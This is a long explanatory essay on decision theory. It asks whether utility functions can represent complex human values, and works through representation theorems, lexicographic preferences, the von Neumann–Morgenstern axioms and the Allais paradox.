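# Can a utility function represent the complexity of human values?

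## What does it mean to say that a utility function represents someone's values?

A utility function assigns a real number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes a person prefers and equal numbers for outcomes the person finds equally good. Economists use these functions to describe consumers, and decision theorists, who study what makes choices rational, use them to describe anyone who has to choose. People have long disagreed about whether such a function could cover everything a person values. A common objection is that human values are too complex, since love, honesty, ambition and the fear of illness do not seem to be amounts of a single thing. The common reply is that a utility function can express any complete and transitive ranking, however intricate. Roughly, this means a ranking that compares every pair of outcomes and never goes in a circle.

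Users of LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence, have debated this question for years. In *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful*, Kaj Sotala (2010) granted that an "insanely complex utility function" could in principle model a person's preferences. But Sotala objected that countless other models could do so too, and that this one is misleading when applied to humans, because their preferences are not stable. In *Against utility functions*, Qiaochu Yuan (2014) wanted people to stop using the term when they discuss ethics for humans. Yuan thought it was at best an occasionally useful metaphor, and at worst led people to believe that they knew their own utility function and to draw bizarre conclusions about what they ought to do.

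In *Fake Utility Functions*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) criticizes people who thought that one simple principle was all anyone needed to program into a superintelligent machine. He writes that a utility function "doesn't have to be simple" and can contain any number of terms. Endriss (2011) states in *Preference Representation*, a set of lecture slides on collective choice, that every complete and transitive preference relation has more than one utility function that represents it.

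Endriss discusses whether a utility function exists, while Sotala is concerned with whether thinking in terms of one helps anyone, so they do not contradict each other. Much of the debate likewise involves people addressing different questions, and finding where they really disagree requires some definitions.

### From comparisons to numbers

An outcome is one complete way things could turn out, described in as much detail as the person ranking it cares about. If someone cares how she gets a job as well as whether she gets it, then getting it honestly and getting it by lying are two different outcomes.

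Preference is defined in terms of whether a person judges one outcome to be at least as good as another. She prefers A to B if she judges A to be at least as good as B but does not judge B to be at least as good as A. She is indifferent between them if she judges each to be at least as good as the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives these definitions and notes that "preference" is used in two ways. Some economists use it only for what a person chooses or is disposed to choose, while most philosophers and decision theorists use it for a judgement that explains the choice. A dispute about values requires the second meaning, because someone who grabs the nearest sandwich may have chosen it without judging the options.

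A person's preference ordering is the full set of these comparisons. It may or may not meet two conditions:

- Completeness: for any two outcomes, the first is at least as good as the second, or the reverse, or both.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.

A utility function u represents an ordering of outcomes if, for every pair A and B, u(A) ≥ u(B) exactly when A is at least as good as B. For a finite set of outcomes, such a function exists if and only if the ordering is complete and transitive; infinite sets need a further condition. Both properties are necessary because the ordering of numbers has them. Of any two numbers, one is at least as large as the other (completeness), and if 7 ≥ 5 and 5 ≥ 2, then 7 ≥ 2 (transitivity).

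Suppose Nadia, an engineer with two children, has applied for a promotion in another city. One of her past projects failed, and the hiring panel does not know about it. She ranks the four outcomes below from best to worst, and the last three columns show three ways to assign numbers to the outcomes that match her ranking.

| Outcome | Career | Family | Honesty | Health | u | u² | Another choice |
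|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest promotion | promoted | weekends only | told the panel | good | 4 | 16 | 1,000 |
| Old job | not promoted | home every evening | told the panel | good | 3 | 9 | 3 |
| Promotion with illness | promoted | weekends only | told the panel | heart trouble | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Promotion by a lie | promoted | weekends only | hid the project | good | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All three columns represent the same ordering, because in each the numbers fall as the ranking goes down. Squaring preserves the order here only because every number is positive. Squaring −3 and 2, for example, would give 9 and 4, reversing their order. Multiplying every number by ten, or adding a hundred to each, would also preserve the ranking.

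The gaps between the scores do change. The honest promotion beats the old job by 1 in the first column, 7 in the second and 997 in the third, and none of these figures is more correct than the others. This sort of utility is ordinal, meaning that the numbers represent only the order of preference. An economics textbook from Macmillan gives the example of three bundles of goods that could be scored 8, 7 and 6, or 8, 7 and 2, or 19, 17 and 16, with each set of scores describing the same consumer equally well. In cardinal utility, the relative sizes of the gaps also have meaning. It is usually based on preferences between gambles, so the person has to be able to rank gambles as well as outcomes.

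Four outcomes make six pairs. If Nadia can answer each pair in three ways (the first is better, the second is better, they are equally good), there are 3⁶ = 729 possible sets of answers, all of them complete. Only 75 are transitive. A utility function can represent each of those 75, but none of the other 654. The 75 include rankings that put the lie at the top and one that treats all four outcomes as equally good. The two conditions restrict how the answers fit together but not what the person cares about, which is why the standard reply can be so sweeping.

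Nadia does not need to have numbers in her head for any of this. The honest promotion has a higher utility because she prefers it, not the other way around, and anyone who knew her six answers could write down the function without asking her anything else. This point caused trouble in the discussion under Yuan's post, where Yuan objected that no real agent knows its utilities to arbitrary precision or can compute them in time to act. Another participant answered that this is a problem for an agent that consults a written-out utility function before each decision, but not for the mathematical notion. That is correct, but it is a large concession, since a function may exist in the mathematical sense even if nobody could ever consult it.

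### One number, many values

Each number in Nadia's table records only her overall verdict, but she reaches that verdict by considering four things. So she hasn't thrown away every value but one, which is what many people suspect when they see a single number.

Phil Price (2021) argues in *Is choosing your favorite an optimization problem* that to say which of three phones she prefers, a buyer has to combine speed, price and battery life into one ranking, whether or not she thinks of it as a function. One phone is fast and expensive with a long battery life, another is fast and cheap with a short battery life, and the third is slow and cheap with a long battery life. She can't have the best of each because no phone on offer combines them. This correctly describes what a buyer needs in order to have a favourite, but she can also buy a phone without a settled view about the others.

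A utility function scores whole outcomes, so the score doesn't have to be a sum of separate scores for each part. Suppose Nadia would want the promotion if she had told the panel the truth, but not if she had lied, because she could not bear to profit from the lie. No fixed number of points for "promotion" can represent this, since the points would have to be positive if she was honest and negative if she lied. But the four outcomes, taken by themselves, are easy to score as wholes: 4 for truth and promotion, 3 for truth without promotion, 2 for lying without promotion, and 1 for lying and promotion. Scoring whole outcomes also accommodates thresholds, diminishing returns and too much of a good thing.

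### What utility is not

The word "utility" is easy to misread because economists once tied it to pleasure. According to another entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some economists, including Hicks and Allen, argued in the 1930s for abandoning cardinal utility to free economics from psychological hedonism, the doctrine that people act for the sake of pleasure. Cardinal utility survived in the work of Frank Ramsey (1926) and then of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern (1944), who found ways to measure the strength of preferences. They treated preference as the basic notion and used numbers to represent it. A person who prefers a painful truth to a pleasant illusion therefore assigns the truth the higher utility. A utility is not a feeling, and the LessWrong post *Pinpointing Utility* calls reading meaning into a raw value "numerology".

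Utility is not money either. Nadia's old job has a higher utility than the promotion that comes with heart trouble, even if it pays less. A utility function also doesn't have to be selfish, because outcomes include what happens to other people. Someone who ranks outcomes purely by how her neighbours fare has a utility function in the same sense as a miser does.

The similarity of names causes the most confusion with utilitarianism, the moral theory that one ought to do whatever brings about the greatest total well-being, counting everyone's equally. Having a utility function does not commit a person to this theory. Someone who thinks telling a lie is worse than forgoing a great deal of happiness can have one. Utilitarians also need to add up well-being across people, and the numbers described so far cannot be used for that. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, two people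 can rank the same options in the same order even if one is delighted by the top option and the other considers it only the least bad.

Even people who avoid these mistakes use the term "utility function" in different ways. *Distinctions when Discussing Utility Functions*, a post from the research group QURI, notes that some use it for what a human being ultimately cares about and others for how much people prefer one kind of widget to another, while programmers use utility functions to optimise things. The mathematics covers all these uses because it requires only a set of options and an ordering, so it doesn't distinguish an ordering that reflects a person's values from one that reflects her taste in widgets.

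The claim that a utility function represents someone's *values* has two parts: that the function matches her preference ordering, and that her preference ordering matches her values. The theorem addresses only the first. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) dispute the second. They identify the belief that preferences adequately represent human values as one of the assumptions behind most current work on making AI systems act as people want, and they argue against it.

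Nadia's ranking puts the lie at the bottom, but it does not show whether she recoils from lying or merely expects the panel to find out. Another applicant with the opposite motive could have the same ranking and hence the same utility function. Describing the outcomes in more detail would bring out some of the difference. For example, one could ask where she ranks a lie that nobody will ever discover. The definition of a utility function does not settle how far one can go in splitting outcomes so that every reason shows up as a difference in rank.

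### Four meanings of "too complex"

People who call human values too complex for a utility function may have any of four claims in mind.

1. *Values are many, and they interact.* Yudkowsky holds that a parent's love for a child and a child's love for a parent do not derive from each other or from any further value, and that there are many more like them.
2. *Describing them takes a great deal of information.* Yudkowsky believes this as well. He compares the hope of compressing human morality into a simple function to the hope of compressing a large computer file to ten bits. Others call this thesis the complexity of value.
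3. *They do not form a complete and transitive ranking.* Some pairs of outcomes may have no ranking at all, or a person's preferences may run in a circle. Sotala quotes the cognitive scientist Tim van Gelder's complaint, from 1995, that utility theories cannot explain why preferences are so often inconsistent.
4. *They are unknown, or not yet formed.* A person may have no view about an outcome until she has thought about it, and her view may depend on how the thinking goes. The LessWrong post *What are we assuming about utility functions?* separates the idea that a utility function is a useful model of people's present preferences from the idea that a person's values would converge on one, given enough time and resources for reflection.

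The standard reply answers the claim that values are many and interact. Nadia's four considerations all went into one function, and forty would have too, provided she could still rank the results. Yudkowsky makes this reply while also insisting that human values contain a great deal of information. The two positions are compatible because a proof that a function exists puts no limit on how long the function would take to write down. The reply does not answer the objection that some of people's comparisons are missing or circular, because it assumes that their preferences are "complete and transitive". Nor does it answer the objection that people have yet to work out some of their values, since there may not yet be a ranking for a function to represent.

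## Does every complete and transitive ranking have a utility function?

Every complete and transitive ranking of finitely many outcomes has a utility function. The same holds for infinitely many outcomes if they can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on without leaving any out. Some rankings of sets too large to number this way have no utility function. Varma (1989), in *Where Utility Functions Do Not Exist*, criticised Fama and Miller's finance textbook for asserting that completeness and transitivity are enough when options consist of quantities that vary continuously. The best-known exception matters to a debate about values because it gives one value absolute priority over another.

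### Counting the outcomes below

When the set of outcomes is finite, each outcome's utility can be the number of outcomes it is at least as good as, including itself. For Nadia's ranking, this gives the numbers in the u column of her table.

This works for any finite set. If A is at least as good as B, then by transitivity A is at least as good as everything B is at least as good as, so A's count is no lower than B's. If A is strictly better than B, A's count also includes A itself, which B's count leaves out, so A's count is higher. If A is not at least as good as B, then by completeness B is strictly better than A, so B's count is higher.

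Counting the worse outcomes can fail when there are infinitely many outcomes. Suppose someone ranks bank balances in whole dollars, debts included, and prefers more money. Every balance is better than infinitely many others, so they would all get the same infinite count. The solution is to list the outcomes in any order and give the one in position i a weight of 1/2ⁱ, so the first gets 1/2 and the second gets 1/4. The utility of A is then the sum of the weights of all outcomes strictly worse than A. This sum never exceeds 1, because all the weights add up to 1.

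If A is at least as good as B, everything strictly worse than B is also strictly worse than A, so A's sum is at least as large as B's. If A is strictly better than B, A's sum also includes B's weight, so it is larger. With the balances listed as 0, 1, −1, 2, −2 and so on, a balance of −1 gets a utility of 1/24, 0 gets 1/6, 1 gets 2/3 and 2 gets 11/12. *An Elementary Proof That Well-Behaved Utility Functions Exist* builds on the same idea, defining an outcome's utility as the measured size of the set of worse outcomes.

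Fishburn (1970), in *Utility Theory for Decision Making*, proves the result by assigning numbers to outcomes one at a time. The first gets 0. Each new outcome gets a higher number than all the earlier ones if it ranks above them, a lower number if it ranks below them, and a fraction between two of their numbers if it ranks between those two outcomes. There is always such a fraction, so the earlier numbers never need to change. Tied outcomes share a number, so the proof works if the groups of tied outcomes can be listed, even if there are too many outcomes to list.

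A set is countable if it is finite or if its members can be put in a numbered list (first, second, third and so on) that includes every one of them. Countable sets are large enough for most purposes. One could list every finite English text by length and then alphabetically, so the outcomes that people could describe in finitely many words form a countable set. Any complete and transitive ranking of these outcomes has a utility function, however intricate the ranking.

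### Gaps and cycles

Conversely, a ranking with gaps or cycles has no utility function, however many options it covers. In a cycle, where A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A, u(A) would have to be larger than itself. In a preferential gap, neither of two options is preferred, but they are not equally good either. Utilities can't represent this, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

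A gap in a ranking can't always be treated as a tie. Fishburn imagines someone who thinks $1,000 is about the best sum to allocate to a project. She prefers $955 to $950, but has no sure preference between $1,080 and either of them. If both comparisons with $1,080 are ties, $950 and $955 must have the same utility as $1,080, and so the same utility as each other, even though she prefers $955.

### A right that outranks any amount of welfare

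Omar, a judge, ranks the possible results of a policy by two measures. One is liberty, the number of hours an innocent prisoner spends free in the coming year, which can be any real number from 0 to 8,760. The other is the welfare of everyone else, which needs only two levels in this example, 1 and 2. Omar believes more liberty is always better, and he considers welfare only to break exact ties in liberty. This is called a lexicographic ordering because dictionaries order words the same way, by the first letter and then, if the first letters match, by the second.

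Omar's ranking is complete and transitive, but it has no utility function. Mandler (2020), in *The lexicographic method in preference theory*, credits this discovery to the economist Gérard Debreu, who published it in 1954. Dean, in *Utility Maximization 2*, a set of lecture slides, proves it by contradiction:

1. Suppose there is a utility function u. For each amount of liberty r, Omar prefers (r, 2) to (r, 1), so u(r, 2) is greater than u(r, 1). These two numbers are the ends of an interval on the number line.
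2. Take any larger amount of liberty, s. Omar prefers (s, 1) to (r, 2) because liberty comes first. The interval for s therefore lies entirely above the interval for r, and no two intervals overlap.
3. Every interval contains a rational number, meaning a fraction made of two whole numbers. Pick one from each interval. Because the intervals do not overlap, different amounts of liberty get different fractions.
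4. The fractions are countable, so the amounts of liberty would have to be countable too. But no list contains every real number from 0 to 8,760. Given any list, one can write down a decimal that differs from the first entry in the first decimal place, from the second entry in the second place, and so on, and this decimal is missing from the list. So u cannot exist.

In Debreu's example, both measures can take any real value, so the outcomes fill a plane. His example only adds outcomes to Omar's ranking, so the same proof applies.

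Omar's ranking has no utility function because every amount of liberty would need its own stretch of the number line, and the line has room for only countably many separate stretches. Mandler shows that a different explanation found in textbooks, that the plane has too many points to fit on a line, is wrong. For measures between 0 and 1, one can give every point of the plane its own number by alternating the digits of its two coordinates, so that 0.123… and 0.456… become 0.142536… (provided one never writes a decimal that ends in endless nines). Someone who ranked outcomes by this number would have no ties and would still have a utility function.

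Fishburn shows that the problem can arise even with a single measure. Someone might want a room to be as close as possible to 20 degrees and, of two temperatures equally far from 20, prefer the warmer. They would rank 21 immediately above 19, 20.5 immediately above 19.5, and so on for every possible distance from 20. A utility function would need a separate interval for each of these pairs, so this harmless tie-breaker is enough to rule one out.

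### Priorities that do have a utility function

Zheng shows in *A Note on Utility Representations of Lexicographic Preferences* that a ranking like Omar's, in which each measure takes real values, has a utility function if and only if every measure except the last takes only countably many values.

So if the right in question is simply respected or violated, Omar has a utility function after all. Let welfare w be any number from 0 upwards. The quantity w/(1 + w) grows with welfare but never reaches 1. Give an outcome the utility w/(1 + w) if the right is violated and 1 + w/(1 + w) if it is respected. A violation with a million units of welfare then scores about 0.999999, while respect for the right with no welfare at all scores 1. It is therefore a mistake to object that, under any utility function, enough welfare must eventually outweigh a right. (Gambles bring in a separate continuity axiom,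 which absolute priorities can violate.)

The same method works for a right with a hundred grades, or for someone who puts the number of innocent people killed ahead of everything else, since that number is always whole. It even works when the grades are all the fractions between 0 and 1. One can list the fractions, reserve a stretch of length 1/2ⁱ for the grade in position i on the list, and arrange the stretches in the order of the grades. The welfare score then determines where each outcome falls within its stretch.

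The priorities that have no utility function are much stranger. Omar has to prefer a policy that gives the prisoner an extra millionth of a second of liberty to one that cures a disease. Few people who say liberty comes before welfare would accept this. Most of them are probably thinking of serious violations of liberty, or violations above some threshold. Debreu's example refutes the standard reply mathematically, but it probably applies to few of the moral views people actually hold.

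### The exact condition, and continuity

A complete and transitive ranking has a utility function if and only if it has a countable order-dense subset. This is a countable set of outcomes, or markers, such that whenever A is strictly better than B, there is a marker M with A at least as good as M and M at least as good as B. For someone who ranks continuous amounts of money and prefers more, the amounts that can be written as fractions can serve as markers. Mandler credits the theorem to Birkhoff (1948) and Debreu (1954), with origins in Cantor's work of 1895.

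A small change to the proof for countable sets shows why markers are enough. Each outcome scores 2 against a marker if it is better than the marker, 1 if it is equally good and 0 if it is worse. (Mandler uses these scores in a related proof.) The outcome's utility is the sum of its scores, with the score against the i-th marker in a list multiplied by 1/2ⁱ. If A is at least as good as B, it scores at least as high as B against every marker. If A is strictly better, some marker lies between them, possibly tied with one of them, and A scores higher against that marker because A and B cannot both tie with it.

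Fishburn also proves the other direction, that a ranking with a utility function must have such markers. For each interval with fractions as its ends, one can choose an outcome whose utility falls inside it, if there is one. These outcomes are countable, and they supply a marker for every pair that has another outcome between them. Any other pair leaves an empty interval between its two utilities. Only countably many such intervals can exist, so one can add an outcome from each end to the markers. Omar's ranking has no countable set of markers because, for every amount of liberty r, nothing lies between (r, 2) and (r, 1), so one of the two would have to be a marker.

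This condition has little to do with whether someone's values make sense, since a person can violate it without contradicting herself or having circular preferences. Fishburn concedes that it has no simple, intuitive interpretation. Chipman, an economist who worked on the problem after Debreu, objected that countability has no intuitive economic appeal, according to *Continuous Multi-utility Representations of Preorders and the Chipman Approach* (2024).

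Continuity is easier to interpret. Preferences are continuous if, whenever A is strictly better than B, every outcome close enough to A is also better than every outcome close enough to B. When outcomes consist of a fixed number of quantities that can take any real value, every complete, transitive and continuous ranking has a utility function, because the outcomes whose quantities are all fractions can serve as markers. The function can also be continuous, so that small changes in the outcome make only small changes in utility. Fishburn explains that economists want this because a shopper with a continuous utility function and a fixed budget always has a best affordable bundle. Without continuity, there may be an endless series of better ones.

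Omar's preferences are not continuous. He prefers five hours of liberty with welfare 2 to five hours with welfare 1, but if the first option loses any liberty at all, he prefers the second. But a ranking can have a utility function without being continuous, as the ranking by alternating digits does. Whether a ranking is continuous depends on which outcomes count as close. Varma (1989) notes in *The Existence and Continuity of Utility Functions* that if the ranking itself determines which outcomes are close, a countable order-dense subset is enough for a continuous utility function. Continuity is a further restriction only when we measure closeness independently of the ranking, for example in hours or dollars.

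### Do real people distinguish only finitely many outcomes?

A defender of the standard reply can dismiss all of this as irrelevant to human beings, because people have limited senses and short lives and so can distinguish only finitely many outcomes. If their ranking of those outcomes is complete and transitive, counting is enough to give them a utility function. This is a good answer for actual decisions, since nobody will ever compare more than a finite number of options.

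However, limited powers of discrimination can undermine transitivity. Fishburn considers a person who likes black coffee and is indifferent between no sugar and one grain, between one grain and two, and so on, but who prefers no sugar to a thousand grains. Transitivity would require her to find all the cups equally good. Because she doesn't, the proof for finite sets does not apply to her. Her preferences may still have a weaker numerical representation, in which she prefers one cup to another only if their numbers differ by more than a fixed amount. Sorting the cups into classes of fifty grains and ranking the classes would misrepresent her preferences, because it would imply that a single grain at the boundary between two classes matters to her.

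The reply also overlooks that some values are rules rather than lists of comparisons. Omar can believe that more liberty always comes first even if he can't notice a microsecond of it. Suppose that the prison's clock records liberty r in steps of h hours. Then r + h × w/(1 + w) is a utility function for Omar's ranking, because one more step of liberty adds h and welfare always adds less than h. If the clock records minutes, h is 1/60. But if the prison buys a clock that records seconds, this function no longer matches Omar's ranking. An extra second of liberty adds only 1/3,600, while a rise in welfare from 0 to 1 adds 1/120, so the rise in welfare ranks higher.

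No single utility function works for every clock, though each clock has one that works for it. Anyone who wanted to write down Omar's values once and apply them to unforeseen cases would do better to write down the rule rather than a utility function.

### Lists of numbers and infinitely small numbers

In *The Foundations of Utility*, Chipman (1960) represented utility as a list of numbers rather than a single number. He compared two lists like words in a dictionary, by the first place where they differ. Omar's utility is then the list (r, w). Chipman proved that every complete and transitive ranking can be represented this way, without assuming anything about the options.

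Mandler gives a simple way to construct the lists. A's list has an entry for every outcome Z, which is 1 if A is at least as good as Z and 0 if it is not. B's list is built the same way. If A is strictly better than B, then by transitivity B never has a 1 where A has a 0, and when Z is A itself, A has a 1 and B has a 0. So at the first entry where the lists differ, A has the 1. To ensure that there is a first such entry, the outcomes Z must be ordered so that every group of them has an earliest member. A theorem of set theory guarantees that such an order exists, but its proof doesn't provide a way to construct one.

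Chipman's lists can be extremely long. Varma points out that for some rankings even an endless list with a first entry, a second entry and so on is too short. A list with an entry for every outcome does little more than restate the ranking, although Mandler finds that shorter lists are often available. Lists also have no rate of exchange between their entries, since no gain in the second can make up for even the smallest loss in the first. Chipman did not consider this a defect, because he thought utility was by nature a list. He also identified a condition, the Axiom of Substitution, under which the list has only one entry.

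Another repair keeps the single number but adds infinitesimals to the number system. *Nonstandard utilities for lexicographically decomposable orderings* (Rizza, 2015) uses an infinitesimal, ε, a number greater than zero but smaller than 1/n for every whole number n. Omar's utility function is then r + εw. If one outcome has more liberty than another, the difference in liberty is an ordinary positive number, which is larger than any infinitesimal, so welfare cannot reverse the ranking. If the amounts of liberty are equal, the outcome with more welfare scores higher. The same ε works for every clock, whereas h worked for only one.

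Infinitesimals are consistent with the ordinary laws of arithmetic. For any finite set of the requirements on ε, some ordinary small number meets them all. A theorem of logic then implies that there is a number system in which ε meets every requirement. Rizza cites a result by Skala that every complete and transitive ranking has a utility function with values in a system of this kind.

These systems are non-Archimedean. With ordinary numbers, which are Archimedean, enough copies of any positive quantity add up to more than any other quantity. Utilities are harder to measure without this property, because no number of copies of ε adds up to 1. The choice of ε is also arbitrary, since 2ε or ε/3 would represent Omar's ranking just as well. And in practice, a computer would store r + εw as two separate numbers, r and w, which is Chipman's list again.

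Neither repair gives a utility function in the usual sense, which requires real numbers. If we relaxed the definition further to allow any ordered scale, an outcome's utility could be the group of all outcomes the person considers exactly as good, with the groups ordered as the person ranks them. Every complete and transitive ranking would then have a utility function, but only because the ranking would serve as its own scale.

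## Are completeness and transitivity enough when outcomes are uncertain?

People rarely choose an outcome directly. Nadia can choose to move for the promotion, but she can't choose whether she will develop heart trouble there. Suppose moving gives her an even chance of either the honest promotion or the promotion with illness, while staying guarantees her old job. She ranks the old job between the other two, so she can't decide whether to move from her ranking alone.

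Averaging the scores in her table can't settle whether she should move, because scores that represent her ranking equally well can give different answers. In the u² column, moving has an average score of (16 + 4)/2 = 10 and staying scores 9, which favors moving. But she could lower the top score from 16 to 10 without changing the ranking. Moving would then average only 7, so staying would score higher.

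Nadia needs a preference between the gambles themselves. A lottery is an option that yields different outcomes with stated probabilities, and a sure outcome counts as a lottery with only one outcome. If her ranking of lotteries is complete and transitive, and has a countable set of markers, then it has an ordinal utility function that gives each lottery a number. Those numbers need not be related in any simple way to the numbers for the outcomes. Expected utility theory adds such a relation. If a lottery yields outcomes x₁, x₂, … with probabilities p₁, p₂, …, its expected utility is p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + …, and a person who maximises expected utility ranks all lotteries by it.

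### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's 1944 theorem identifies whose preferences fit this pattern. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) states it with four axioms. The first two are completeness and transitivity, now applied to lotteries. The other two, for any lotteries L, M and N, are:
- Continuity: if L is at least as good as M, and M at least as good as N, then for some probability p, M is exactly as good as a lottery that yields L with probability p and N otherwise.
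- Independence: for any probability p above zero, L is at least as good as M exactly when "L with probability p, otherwise N" is at least as good as "M with probability p, otherwise N".

For a finite set of outcomes, a person's preferences over lotteries satisfy all four axioms if and only if her ranking of the lotteries matches their expected utility under some utility function on the outcomes. The theorem also assumes that a lottery whose prizes are lotteries is as good as a one-stage lottery with the same overall probabilities. *Risk*, a chapter of a course text on decision theory, counts this as a fifth axiom, Reduction. Someone who enjoys the suspense of a second draw violates it, unless we count the suspense as part of the outcome.

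Von Neumann and Morgenstern did not list independence among their axioms. According to *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences* (Fishburn and Wakker, 1995), von Neumann and Morgenstern assumed it implicitly by mixing whole classes of equally good lotteries instead of single lotteries. This confused their readers for years. Marschak and Nash published the first explicit statements of the axiom in 1950.

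The proof is short:

1. Let B be the best outcome and W the worst. (If these are equally good, all lotteries are equally good and every outcome can have utility 0.) A higher chance of B is always better. For example, compare a 70% chance of B with a 60% chance, with W as the only other prize. Both lotteries contain a 60% chance of B and a 30% chance of W. They differ only in the remaining 10%, so by independence she prefers the lottery where that 10% yields B.
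2. By continuity, each outcome x is exactly as good as some lottery between B and W. Let u(x) be the chance of B in that lottery. There is only one such chance, since a higher one would be better and a lower one worse.
3. Take any lottery and replace each outcome in it with the matching lottery between B and W. By independence, the result is exactly as good as the original.
4. The only prizes left are B and W, and the overall chance of B is p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + …, the expected utility of the original lottery. She prefers higher chances of B, so she ranks lotteries by expected utility.

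The chapter *Preferences and Utility* in the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* uses much the same proof but takes the preference for higher chances of the better prize as an axiom. Conversely, anyone who ranks lotteries by expected utility satisfies independence, because mixing in N adds the same amount to both sides of the comparison.

### Measuring the gaps

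The proof also provides a way to measure utility. Leaving the lie aside, we can give the honest promotion a utility of 1 and the promotion with illness a utility of 0. We then ask Nadia what chance of staying healthy would make moving exactly as good as keeping her old job. If she answers 3/4, her old job has a utility of 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 3/4. Moving with an even chance of staying healthy has a utility of only 1/2, so she should stay. If her doctor told her that the risk of heart trouble was 10%, moving would have a utility of 0.9 and she should go.

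The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. If she had scored the illness 1 and the honest promotion 5, her old job would have scored 4, still three quarters of the way up. Any two utility functions that represent the same preferences in this way are related by u′ = au + b, with a positive (here a = 4 and b = 1), just as Celsius and Fahrenheit are. Because this conversion preserves the relative sizes of the gaps, the function is cardinal. On both scales, the step from illness to the old job is three times the step from the old job to the honest promotion. Squaring the original scores would change that ratio, turning 3/4 into 9/16 and implying that she was willing to move at a 56% chance of good health.

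It is less clear what the gaps measure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a person for whom each extra dollar matters less than the last, and a miser who values every dollar equally but dislikes risk. The two may turn down the same gambles, and expected utility theory then assigns them the same curved utility function. Nadia's 3/4 could likewise come from a strong dislike of illness or from general caution. *On The Independence Axiom*, an essay on LessWrong, warns that "maximise expected utility" sounds like advice to average how much one values each result, but the theorem's utilities come from choices between gambles and need not match those values.

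### Absolute priorities and small risks

Omar, the judge, had a utility function when the right was simply respected or violated. With welfare w, its value was w/(1 + w) if the right was violated and 1 + w/(1 + w) if it was respected. This function ranks sure outcomes correctly, but ranking uncertain options by its expected value does not give absolute priority to the right.

Respecting the right scores 1.5 with welfare 1 and 1.75 with welfare 3, while a violation with no welfare scores 0. Since 6/7 × 1.75 = 1.5, Omar would accept any risk of violation below 1/7 to raise welfare from 1 to 3. A different utility function would change the threshold but could never reduce it to zero. If Omar refuses to add any risk of violation, his preferences violate continuity. He then ranks welfare 1 for certain below welfare 3 for certain but above every gamble that might violate the right, so no mixture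 of welfare 3 and the violation is exactly as good as welfare 1 for certain.

He may no longer have even an ordinal utility function. If he ranks lotteries by the chance of a violation and considers welfare only to break exact ties, his ranking has the same structure as the one in Debreu's example, because a probability can take any value from 0 to 1.

Many people who say that no chance of winning $10 could justify any risk of death would still cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. A judge who let the tiniest risk of a violation override everything else could approve almost no policy. Still, some philosophers reject continuity for catastrophes. Bartha and DesRoches (2021) defend a lexicographic theory that does so as a version of the precautionary principle, and Stefánsson (2024) objects that it is too sensitive to trivial differences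 in the harm to be avoided. I think few people's values violate continuity once they consider everyday risks, and independence is much harder to defend.

### The Allais choices

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais published a set of choices that many people make and that no expected utility function can represent. Imagine a draw from a hundred numbered tickets, with these prizes:

| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
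|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Many people choose A, the certain $1 million, over B. Many of the same people choose D over C, because an 11% chance and a 10% chance feel about the same and $5 million is much more than $1 million.

Write u(0), u(1) and u(5) for the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million. If someone who prefers A to B maximises expected utility, then

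u(1) > 0.89u(1) + 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0),

and subtracting 0.89u(1) from both sides leaves

0.11u(1) > 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0).

If she also prefers D to C, then

0.10u(5) + 0.90u(0) > 0.11u(1) + 0.89u(0),

and subtracting 0.89u(0) from both sides leaves

0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0) > 0.11u(1).

The two results contradict each other whatever the three utilities are. The choices violate independence because A and B give the same prize on tickets 12–100, as do C and D, and on the remaining tickets A is identical to C and B is identical to D.

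Machina (1982), in *Expected Utility Analysis without the Independence Axiom*, wrote that experiments show people systematically violating the independence axiom. Not everyone violates it, however. Buchak (2017), in *Replies to Commentators*, reports that about 40% of the subjects in two experiments by MacCrimmon made the Allais choices. A larger share, 80% in one experiment and 50% in the other, picked the reasoning behind those choices as more logical. When Oliver replaced the money with health outcomes, 14 of 38 subjects showed the same pattern of choices.

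Someone can make both Allais choices and still have a complete and transitive ranking of every lottery over these prizes. Lara Buchak's theory, risk-weighted expected utility, gives such a ranking. It starts with the utility of the worst prize. Then, for each step up to a better prize, it adds the gain in utility multiplied by r(p), where p is the chance of getting at least that prize and r is a function that expresses the person's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected utility, as *Buchak on risk and rationality* (2014) explains. If r(p) = p², unlikely improvements get less weight than their probability.

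Take Buchak's own example, with r(p) = p² and utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for the three prizes:

- A scores 1.
- B scores 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9901.
- C scores 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121.
- D scores 0.10² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.02.

The formula ranks A above B and D above C. It also gives every other lottery a number, so this person has an ordinal utility function over lotteries. But her ranking doesn't match the expected value of any utility function over prizes.

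### Is it irrational to violate independence?

A review of Buchak's *Risk and Rationality* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews lists three responses to the Allais paradox: reject expected utility theory, call the choices irrational, or re-describe the outcomes to remove the conflict (for instance, by counting "nothing, with regret" as a different prize from "nothing"). If the descriptions stay as they are, one has to decide whether rationality requires independence.

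The classic argument for the independence axiom is that the prizes in a lottery exclude one another. A left shoe is worth more to someone who has the right one, but nobody receives two prizes from one draw, so one prize can't make another more useful. HET Website's *The Early Debates* gives the example of someone who prefers a ticket to Paris to a ticket to London. A chance of getting London theatre vouchers instead of either ticket gives her no reason to change her mind. Paul Samuelson, who had hesitated over the axiom, wrote in 1952 that brooding over the words "mutually-exclusive" had convinced him. Leonard Savage was at first drawn to the Allais choices, but decided that he had made an error after comparing the prizes for each lottery ticket.

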